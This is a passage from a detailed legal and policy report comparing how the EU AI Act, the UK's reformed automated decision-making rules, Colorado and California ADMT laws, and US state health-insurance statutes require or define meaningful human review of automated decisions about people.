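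The omnibus did not change what Article 14 requires. The Commission's online text marks the passages that the omnibus added or amended, and none are in this article. The labelling duty in Article 50 also kept its original date. But the omnibus did narrow the reach of the high-risk rules. Orrick reports that fewer of the Act's duties now apply to machinery, and that the Commission can limit the Act where other product laws contain equivalent requirements for AI. The omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude systems that serve only convenience or performance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

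### Unfinished standards and guidance

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Once the Commission has cited a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it can presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements. Without such a standard, the software company has to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means for a CV tool.

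The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. It was open for public comment from August until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute. DIN's contents list for the draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. None of these is called prior approval, which fits Baum and Laux's reading, although an alert could in principle hold a decision until someone responds. However, the section on remote biometric identification includes a clause on technically preventing unreviewed outputs. Other clauses cover how quickly a person must react, what to do if real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and testing for automation bias. Requiring providers to test for this bias would go further than Article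 14, which only mentions people being "aware" of it.

The European Commission has been slower to explain oversight than classification. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover only whether a system is high-risk. In them, the Commission promises further guidelines on how to meet the requirements but gives no date. McClune complains that nobody says exactly how to comply with the oversight rules or enforce them. This is somewhat unfair to AESIA, but it reasonably describes the official position across the EU.

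Even with a finished standard, authorities would have to decide how to test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist could confirm in a morning that the CV tool has an override button and that the recruiters completed their training. The inspector would need a trial with planted errors to learn whether those recruiters would notice the missing work histories, and would have to decide how many misses are acceptable. Baum and Laux consider setting that threshold a hard problem because there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

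## Britain's move from prohibition to safeguards

Until February 2026, the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU law, contained the same prohibition in Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now leave most significant decisions about people to software if they put certain safeguards in place. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change is not retroactive, so the old article still governs a refusal that software issued in January 2026.

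The safeguards in Article 22C require an organisation to tell people about the automated decisions it has taken about them, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. EU companies that rely on the contract or consent exceptions already have much the same duties, but a British bank no longer has to fit within an exception first. It could let software refuse the loan applicant with two part-time jobs without showing that automation was necessary for the contract. It would have to notify the applicant and, as is now the ordinary rule in Britain, have a person review the refusal if the applicant asked.

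Human review therefore has two legal roles, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils. It helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and it is a compliance task in itself. The Act is more specific about the first role. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22C requires only "human intervention" afterwards, and does not specify that the person must read the file or have the authority to change the result. A token review would presumably not comply, because people must also be able to contest the decision. But review after the decision is the only human review that many applicants will get, and the Act leaves its standard largely to the regulator and ministers.

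### Where stricter rules remain

Article 22B keeps a prohibition for sensitive data. Software may not make a significant decision alone if the decision rests even partly on such data, unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The second is that there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Because partial reliance on sensitive data is enough, one question about long-term illness on the loan form could bring the whole decision under the stricter rule. Software also may not make a significant decision alone if the organisation's legal ground for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", a new category of pre-approved public-interest purposes that needs no balancing against people's rights.

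The police have a parallel set of rules, which cover only decisions with adverse effects. The police can withhold the safeguards where, for example, telling a suspect about a decision would prejudice an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review is weaker than prior approval because it comes after the decision. But the suspect doesn't have to request it, so it doesn't depend on their knowing their rights, and they may never learn that it happened.

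The intelligence services face the loosest test. Their restriction applies only to "entirely automated" decisions, meaning those made through a process with no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who has an hour to stop each decision from a dashboard has that opportunity, even if they never open a file.

### The regulator's test of meaningful involvement

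For everyone else, much depends on what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the reviewer should meet five criteria:

- They assess the decision at a point when their review can actually affect the outcome.
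- They are able to influence the outcome.
- They have the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- They have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- They take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision about a person. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

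The first criterion implies that a person must step in before the organisation applies the decision, while they can still change it. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software sets credit card limits in real time, with staff reviewing a case only if the customer challenges the result. Letting customers challenge the result may satisfy Article 22C, but the original decision is still automated.

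Spot checks are not enough, because if a manager checks one decision in twenty, the other nineteen are made without human involvement. Sampling may still be the best way to discover that the software miscounts second salaries, but it doesn't change the legal status of the unchecked decisions. Typing in the data does not count as human involvement either, and neither does designing the system, because design happens long before the software makes a decision about any particular person. Baum and Laux would place some auditors and designers on the loop, but the ICO is concerned with whether a person was involved in an individual decision, and its approach to that question seems right.

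The ICO uses examples to explain what counts as a decision, when a decision is solely automated and significant, and when a person is meaningfully involved. A lettings platform analyses someone's rental history, landlords' ratings, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals", then allows or blocks the lease of an expensive property. This is a decision because the system evaluates the person. By contrast, a shop's system that rejects a type of payment card the business has chosen not to accept only applies a rule that a human set. When an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets their pay for each shift, with nobody reviewing the result, the decision is solely automated, and it is significant because it affects what the worker earns. When a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data before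 issuing a warning, the ICO counts this as meaningful involvement.

The ICO's attendance example is an easy case. It omits facts that would be in dispute, such as how long the manager spent on the case and whether anyone asked the employee for an explanation. The Amsterdam appeal court wanted this kind of evidence in the Uber litigation. The distinction between evaluating a person and applying a fixed rule could also be disputed. A company that closes accounts below a certain customer rating might argue that it merely applies a rule set by its managers. The rating is probably itself an evaluation of the person, but the payment card example does not settle the point.

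### Employers who thought a person was deciding

The ICO had already found that the test was hard to apply in hiring. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) explains that most had thought their tools only supported decisions. They therefore lacked enough safeguards, including telling candidates what was happening.

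The retailer's CV tool rejects 1,900 candidates on its own. Recruiters who carefully read the 100 CVs it recommends and choose ten people can still reasonably feel that they are making the decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says human review must reach every candidate, "not just those who score highly". The ICO accepts that these tools exist to reduce human labour. An employer that follows its advice therefore has to give up much of the labour saving or accept that it is making automated decisions and provide the safeguards.

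This second option distinguishes Britain from the EU. An EU company whose reviewers only rubber-stamp its software's decisions may have made a prohibited decision. A British company in the same position has usually done nothing unlawful by automating, so long as it tells people and offers them review. British companies therefore have less reason to pretend that a person decided, but they still have some, because a company that describes its software as "decision support" can avoid the safeguards until someone challenges the description. To remove that incentive, *The Data Use and Access Bill* (delli Santi, 2025), a briefing to MPs from the campaigners at Open Rights Group, recommended extending the rights under Article 22 to partly automated decisions, but Parliament did not do so.

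### The final guidance and the statutory code

The ICO's consultation on its draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026. The ICO had promised the final guidance for that summer, but it was still to come on 17 August, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). Regulations in force since 12 May also require the Information Commissioner to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Arnold & Porter expects the code to take effect in 2027 at the earliest.

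In an April 2026 letter quoted in Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), Ian Murray, then the minister responsible, described such codes as "authoritative, non-binding guidance" that introduces no new policy. "Non-binding" slightly understates the code's legal effect because, according to Arnold & Porter, courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases and the ICO must have regard to it when enforcing the law. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

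Ministers could also overrule the ICO's test. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. The regulations could require more of reviewers, or they could declare that spot checks are enough for some class of decisions, which would then need none of the Article 22C safeguards.

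### The government's case

The government considered the old rules too complex. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, it wanted to remove unnecessary hurdles and encourage innovation and efficiency while keeping robust safeguards against unfairness. Software can decide faster than staff and apply the same policy to everyone. The loan applicant might even be better off with an instant refusal and a quick review than with a week's wait for an officer who signs without reading.

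During the debates on the bill, the minister told peers that its provisions would ensure "people's futures are not being decided by an automated machine". A parliamentarian who had proposed amendments was not convinced, and said so in Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*. The doubt was justified, because the Act expressly allows a machine to decide and guarantees only that the person affected can bring in a human afterwards.

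The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the draft impact assessment that accompanies the guidance, cites a 2024 government survey in which 1% of businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making, as did 10% of large ones. The ICO infers that true automation is rare because many systems keep some human involvement. Its own recruitment findings make that inference doubtful. If employers mistake automated decisions for decision support, they will make the same mistake in a survey, and the real figure could be well above 1%.

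Finance is further along, with three quarters of firms reporting that they used AI in 2024. Of their AI applications, 55% involved automated decisions, but only 2% of those were fully autonomous. The 55% must therefore include systems in which people still take part, so it does not measure solely automated decisions in the legal sense. In government, a public register listed more than 100 algorithmic tools by November 2025, including tools for detecting welfare fraud and for tax investigation.

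The assessment also reports that 84% of organisations using AI check its outputs, 67% check them significantly and 2% have no oversight. These figures offer limited reassurance because the survey covered all kinds of AI, not only AI used for decisions about people, and relied on self-reporting. A company that inspects a few outputs each month could truthfully say that it checks them, yet still fail the ICO's test for those it doesn't inspect.

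Evidence that the old prohibition held back useful automation is weaker. Among larger firms, 34% named regulatory compliance as one of the main barriers to adopting AI, and 37% of business leaders had no plans to adopt it, largely because the rules were unclear. Both findings support clearer rules at least as well as looser ones, and the ICO acknowledges that the reform has increased the need for clarity. The largest saving in the assessment is £1.6 billion by 2030–31 from algorithms that detect benefit fraud. The Department for Work and Pensions made that estimate in 2023, under the old law, so it does not measure any additional saving from the reform.

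### The Joint Committee's objection

On 14 September, seven months after the new articles took effect, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for tighter rules in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee held ten oral evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. It heard of AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. It concluded that people often do not know that AI has affected them, and so cannot seek a remedy.

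The committee treats the limits of human oversight as one of the weaknesses in existing protection. It does not accept that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop amounts to meaningful involvement. In *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Tom Crick, a government chief scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, says a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. He adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

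The ICO's five criteria do not fully cover independence in this sense. A trained credit officer with full authority could read the whole loan file and still be swayed by the software's refusal at the top of the screen. The most direct remedy would be for the officer to assess the file before seeing the software's rating, but the software would then save the bank little time. The ICO's list also omits Crick's point about time, since it covers when the review happens but not how long the reviewer has.

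The committee calls for stronger UK GDPR rules on automated decisions and greater legal clarity, so that the safeguards work in practice (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). It also wants a dedicated AI Bill and a single AI regulator. Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI with significant effects on people, and give "a full and comprehensible explanation" of its purpose (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). Under Article 22C, the rejected job candidates in the ICO's study had a right to information only if the tool had decided alone, and their prospective employers believed that it hadn't. The proposed duty would help such candidates because it would apply whether or not the employer thought the tool had decided alone.

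The committee also recommends prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. This approval would be permission to supply or use the system, so it would not put a person in the loop for each decision.

The government had two months to respond. The deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The organisation has joined others in writing to the Prime Minister to object. In July 2024, ministers promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but Rijo found that no AI Bill had appeared by October 2026.

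### What an official must find out before signing

Officials who sign off an AI recommendation also have duties under administrative law, which applies to public bodies whether or not a decision is automated. One duty, from the Tameside case (a 1970s dispute between the education secretary and a council over its schools), is to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies this duty to councils that use AI, and warns that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of the key inputs.

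Suppose a council's software counts one salary twice and recommends that an official refuse someone housing support. The correct payslips are in the file. If the official signs the refusal without opening the file, the applicant can argue that the official took no reasonable steps to find out what they earn. That argument would be stronger if staff already knew that the software sometimes misread payslips, and weaker if the official had checked the file and the mistake lay in a supplier's database that the council had no reason to doubt.

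This could matter most when an official's involvement counts as meaningful. The decision is then no longer solely automated, so the applicant loses the data protection rights in Article 22C to obtain human intervention and contest the decision, but the Tameside duty still applies.

The duty is fairly lenient, however. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* places it within the law on rationality, under which courts generally give public bodies considerable room to judge how much inquiry is enough. Courts may expect more when liberty is at stake. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, discusses a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary has a stricter duty of inquiry in some decisions to detain migrants. An applicant for housing support would have to go to court to enforce the duty, and if they won, the council would usually only have to decide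 again. The duty does not help the bank's loan applicant, because the bank is a private company.

It is harder to say how the duty works when no official takes part. A council might argue that it made its inquiries when it tested the software. The applicant could reply that no amount of testing would have revealed the applicant's income.

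## Colorado and California: when human review counts

From 1 January 2027, Colorado and California will regulate automated decisions about people, but neither will generally require a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. Like Britain, both states use human involvement to help determine whether their rules apply. California covers a system only if a business uses it to decide without human involvement, whereas Colorado covers a system that "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes that decision. Both states call the software automated decision-making technology (ADMT).

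An employer can fall outside California's rules altogether by adding a competent recruiter to its hiring process. Colorado presumes that its rules still apply to that employer. To rebut the presumption, the employer needs evidence that the recruiter did more than follow the software.

### California's three-part test

California's regulations under its main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, apply to software that substantially replaces human decision-making, according to *A view from DC*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Software does this when a business relies on its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the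 decision based on that analysis.

Suppose the retailer with the CV-screening tool is recruiting in California. A trained manager who reads the CVs as well as the scores and can reject the tool's advice probably meets all three conditions. A manager who only clicks "approve" does not meet the second condition. But, as in Britain, a manager who reads only the 100 CVs that the tool recommends is not involved in the 1,900 rejections.

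The rules are demanding, so businesses have good reason to want to fall outside them. A covered business must notify people when or before it collects their personal information. The notice must explain how the software works, whether its output is the only factor in the decision, what any human does, and how the business would decide about someone who opts out. People can also ask how the software processed their information, what the output was and how the business used it. For significant decisions, the business must let people either opt out of the software's use or appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision.

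According to Zweifel-Keegan, that last duty does not apply if the business uses the software solely to assess someone's ability to perform, for a hiring or admissions decision, and the software works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. A rejected applicant in California may therefore have no right to a human reviewer even if no human saw the application. The retailer's tool, which records no work history for anyone with a two-column CV, arguably does not work for its purpose, but someone would have to discover the fault before they could make that argument.

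California's rules also exclude many smaller companies. They cover a business only if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's law has no such threshold and also applies to non-profit organisations.

### What counts as influence in Colorado

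The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines ADMT to include software whose output someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The act applies to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. California's list does not include insurance or public benefits. Colorado's act also covers decisions about price and other terms if they would seriously limit someone's access to something on its list, so it could apply to a bank that grants a loan at a rate the applicant can't realistically afford.

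An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people or by limiting the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

The act does not apply when software only summarises or organises information for a human to review, as long as it produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. The retailer could have its tool write a short summary of each CV and leave the recruiters to compare candidates. This might lead to better decisions, since the recruiters would have to form their own view. But a summary that leaves out someone's work history can harm an applicant as much as a low score, and the retailer might well conclude that it did not have to notify the applicant.

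The employment category is also limited to work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship. Drivers like those in the Uber cases would probably fall outside it if they worked as independent contractors.

### The hiring manager who saw the score

Colorado's legislature authorised the Attorney General to clarify "materially influence" through presumptions and examples, and the Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters. Under Rule 6.2, an output is presumed to materially influence a decision if it is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". In hiring, the deployer is the employer, so once a recruiter has seen a candidate's score, the employer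 has to show that the score did not materially influence the decision.

Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the score "was seen by the decision maker during the decision", but the manager can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". In a second version, the manager also makes the final decision, but picks whoever the software ranked first without examining anything else, and so cannot rebut the presumption.

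The rules also list the kinds of evidence that help. The employer can show that the person deciding carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output", and had the time reasonably necessary to do this, the authority to conduct their own review, and expertise in the subject. The time criterion is a useful addition that the British criteria lack, since a recruiter with seven seconds per CV would struggle to meet it, whatever their training.

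An employer can also point to a decision that went against the software's output, which is good evidence that the software did not control the result in that case. But relying heavily on such evidence could encourage managers to overrule the software occasionally just to create a record of disagreement, whether or not the candidate deserved a different result.

A table shows how the two states would probably treat the same employer.

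| How the employer decides | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| The software rejects a candidate and nobody looks | Rules apply | Rules apply |
| A manager hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else | Rules apply | Rules apply, with no rebuttal |
| A manager studies work samples, interviews everyone, sees the scores and keeps evidence of the review | Rules do not apply | Rules presumed to apply, but the employer can probably rebut this |
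| A manager does the same work but keeps no evidence of it | Rules do not apply, though the employer may struggle to prove it | Rules apply, because the presumption stands |

The two tests can also give different results when the review is real and well documented. Suppose the manager interviews two finalists, finds them equally good and chooses the one with the higher score. California's rules would not apply, because a competent person analysed the relevant information and made the decision. Colorado's statutory definition seems to apply, because the score affected the outcome. The manager could still produce everything on the list of evidence, since time, authority and expertise show only that someone was able to decide without the software.

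The draft rules published in August also presumed that an output influenced a decision if it limited the options or set a threshold, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026). A tool that forwards only 100 CVs would meet that test. Staney quotes the firm's reading of the adopted rules: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

### From a refusal to a human review

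Before using a covered system, a Colorado deployer must give notice, which can be a prominent public posting. The act requires more detailed disclosure only after a decision goes against someone. The deployer then has 30 days from the decision to send that person a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it, instructions for requesting more information, and an explanation of their rights. According to Staney, the adopted rules also give the deployer 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to confirm a request for human review, and 45 days to complete the review.

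If the retailer rejected an applicant on 1 March 2027, it could wait until 31 March to send the disclosure. If the applicant asked for a review that day, the result might not come until 15 May, and by then someone else could have been doing the job for weeks. The delay would matter less to the loan applicant with two part-time jobs, since a bank can still grant a loan in May.

The disclosure may matter more than the review, because people can learn from it what went wrong. In an example from the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), citing the applicant's credit score and length of employment would be enough, but citing "internal standards or policies" would not. If a principal reason was a score, the deployer would have to disclose that score and identify the personal data behind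 it. Deployers would also have to describe any human reviewer's role, for example that an employer gives the software's score the same weight as its human interviewers' scores.

A disclosure like this could show an applicant with ten years' experience that the retailer's tool had recorded none. The applicant could then ask the retailer to correct the data. The act's right of correction covers factually incorrect or materially inaccurate personal data but not opinions, predictions or scores, so the applicant could not use it to demand a higher score. They would need the human review to have the decision itself reconsidered.

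Under the act, "meaningful human review" requires a reviewer who is trained for the task and has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must also not "default to the system output". This last requirement goes further than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which only requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. It will be hard to enforce, because upholding a refusal does not prove that the reviewer defaulted to the software.

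AI "may not assist" in this review, according to the adopted text that Staney quotes. The August draft had the same restriction, and MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes it as a bar on using automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to assist the reviewer. The reviewer may presumably look at the original score, since the act requires them to understand it, but could not ask a second AI system to reassess the candidate. It is less clear whether they could use a tool that only summarises a long file, because the act's definition of ADMT excludes some tools of that kind. The ban protects the reviewer from a second source of automation bias, but it also rules out a second system that might have quickly detected the missing work history.

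The deployer has to provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The adopted rules specify when companies can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). They also extend the act to automated decisions about existing loans. The August definition of a financial service included granting credit and providing bank accounts but did not mention loan servicing or debt collection.

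A lender that already sends a refusal notice under federal credit law does not have to send a second one under Colorado's act if the first contains everything the act requires. Insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying with the act in their insurance business. Most of the act does not apply to health-care organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions.

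### What each design rewards

California gives companies a reason to involve a real reviewer before the decision. If the retailer has trained managers read every application, it avoids the notices, access requests and any appeals. Applicants get a person's attention without having to ask for it, which for most of them is better than an appeal they might never hear about.

As in Britain, the weakness is that each company judges whether its own reviewers qualify. If a company calls rubber-stamping "human involvement", honestly or not, it won't send an ADMT notice, and applicants will have little reason to suspect that software made the decision.

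In Colorado, an employer gains nothing from a nominal reviewer. It can either make the review real and keep evidence of it, or accept that the act applies, which may well be cheaper. If the retailer hires ten of its 2,000 applicants, it must disclose 1,990 refusals, but software can presumably write most of the letters. If one in fifty of those people asks for a review, a person must examine about 40 files. To rebut the presumption for all 2,000 applicants, the retailer would need evidence that a person analyzed each application independently and had enough time to do so, even though it automated the process to save that time.

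Many employers have no such evidence. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they decided on a candidate, although companies did track how quickly recruiters worked. An employer that chooses to comply with Colorado's act has little reason under it to involve a person before the decision, and could take its recruiters out of the loop entirely. The act removes the benefit of having a token reviewer and gives employers only a modest benefit for having a real one, relying mainly on disclosure and review on request.

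Self-assessment is also a problem under Colorado's design. An employer that is confident it can rebut the presumption may decide that it owes nobody a notice, and nobody tests its evidence unless the Attorney General investigates. But if the employer turns out to lack that evidence, the presumption counts against it. A cautious employer would probably post the public notice anyway, since it costs almost nothing.

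### What Colorado dropped from its 2024 act

Colorado's 2026 act replaced a more ambitious 2024 law that never took effect. The 2024 law was meant to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

Senators introduced the replacement bill on 1 May 2026, and the legislature passed it on 12 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official record of the bill, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The governor signed the bill on 14 May.

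The legislature left out mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments, detailed consumer disclosures and the duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It kept the right to a human reviewer, with a qualification similar to the old one. The 2024 act let people appeal against an adverse decision, and the appeal had to allow for human review "if feasible", according to DCI Consulting's *Colorado Passes First Statewide AI Bias Audit Law*. Under the new condition, human review is required only if it is commercially reasonable.

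This changes who is likely to find a fault. Under the 2024 act, the retailer would have had to assess its CV tool as a whole, and a competent assessment might have revealed that the tool could not read two-column CVs. The retailer could then have fixed it for every applicant. Under the 2026 act, developers must still tell deployers about a system's known limitations, but nobody knows about this one. The fault is more likely to come to light when a rejected applicant reads the disclosure and complains. A reviewer who corrects that applicant's file may never learn that about 150 others had the same problem.

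Ordinary discrimination law still applies. If a covered system contributes to unlawful discrimination, the 2026 act holds the developer and the deployer each responsible in proportion to their fault. It also voids contract terms that would shift liability for a company's own conduct onto the other party.

### Objections from business and from privacy groups

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected to the timetable and the presumption. Crenshaw (2026) set out its case in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the public hearing on 26 October. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the publication of the final rules and the start of the duties, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The Attorney General's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations"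 at first, and Crenshaw objected that this statement neither bound the office nor defined such violations. The Chamber also complained that the office had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs.

These complaints are partly justified. The Attorney General adopted the rules six weeks before they were due to apply, and in early December Staney still described them as not yet final. An employer would struggle to design a system for recording its managers' reasoning in so little time, especially over Christmas.

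The Chamber asked the Attorney General to narrow the rule's presumption to the statutory standard. The act does require that the output affect the outcome, and a manager can look at a score without being influenced by it. But the legislature expressly allowed the Attorney General to adopt presumptions, and this one can be rebutted. It also places the burden on the party that has the evidence, since a rejected candidate cannot know how long the manager spent on the file.

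CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, complained in July that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's. It warned that unclear rules could discourage innovation and leave companies with different duties in different states. The hiring manager's employer would face such a difference, because the manager's careful but undocumented review would put it outside one state's rules and inside the other's. At the October hearing, technology and banking groups said the rules might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

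The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) instead joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules. EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the same hearing. The adopted rules gave the business groups no delay and kept the presumption.

### The court order suspending enforcement

Only the Attorney General can enforce the act's duties on disclosure and human review. An applicant whose employer ignores a request for review can complain to the Attorney General, but the act gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, the Attorney General must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, if correction seems possible and the company has not violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. For the financial year 2026–27, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for this work, assuming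 it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department probably could not check many employers' evidence with that funding.

Colorado's Attorney General, Philip Weiser, cannot enforce the new act for now. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, challenged the 2024 act in federal court, and on 27 April Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology consultancy. The legislature replaced the law less than three weeks later, but Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suspension continued. According to Staney, it lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. The new act still takes effect on 1 January, so employers will have to comply, but the Attorney General may not be able to take action against those that don't.

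## Medical decisions in the United States

US rules require a clinician for some medical decisions and let software make others. In a growing number of states, a clinician must approve any refusal of treatment by a health insurer. But the federal government has cleared software that diagnoses an eye disease with no clinician involved. Utah, which restricts insurers' use of AI, is also testing software that may eventually renew prescriptions alone.

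### Insurers need a clinician to refuse

US health insurers often require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get the insurer's agreement before treating a patient. The insurer can refuse if it considers the treatment medically unnecessary. In a 2025 survey by state insurance commissioners, 68% of companies selling individual major medical insurance were using or exploring AI for prior authorisation approvals, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

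California passed the best-known restriction in September 2024. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may use AI to help, but the tools must follow clinical criteria, avoid discrimination and be open to audit, according to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The office of Senator Becker, who introduced the bill, argued that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's history and needs. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, also supported the bill.

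Illinois passed a law on AI in health insurance in the same year, and Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025, according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. In 2026, Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Utah and Washington joined them, and Maryland passed a second law. At least 12 states have now passed such laws.

State laws differ in strength. Alabama's prohibits AI from being the only decision-maker, according to *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, from the trade publication Becker's. Washington's stricter law allows only licensed professionals to refuse a request as medically unnecessary, and they must evaluate the patient's clinical history and can't base the refusal solely on AI, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. National Law Review reports that Washington's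 insurers must also disclose the percentage of their prior authorisation denials that AI aided. Maryland's new law is mainly about monitoring. Insurers there must report their refusals every quarter, and the insurance commissioner can investigate a significant rise, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*.

State laws do not protect everyone. InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to rein in health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results* reports that about 90 million people have state-regulated plans, and that state laws do not reach the 156 million with employer plans, which federal law governs. This probably overstates the gap, because states can regulate insurers that sell coverage to employers. The exemption from state law matters most where the employer pays the claims itself. President Trump also signed an order in December 2025 that seeks to override most state AI laws.

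Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, has a similar federal rule. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review the case. A 2023 regulation from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, requires plans to consider each patient's circumstances. In February 2024 guidance, CMS added that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end care based on the prediction alone.

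### Approve alone, refuse only with a person

These laws generally leave insurers free to automate approvals. Georgia's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is unusually explicit. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it lets AI take part in decisions but bars insurers from using it to refuse a request unless a licensed provider reviews and approves the refusal. California's law is less clear. Its text lets only clinicians deny or modify requests but allows other staff to approve them. However, Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* interprets it as requiring a qualified professional for any decision on medical necessity, which would also rule out approvals by software alone.

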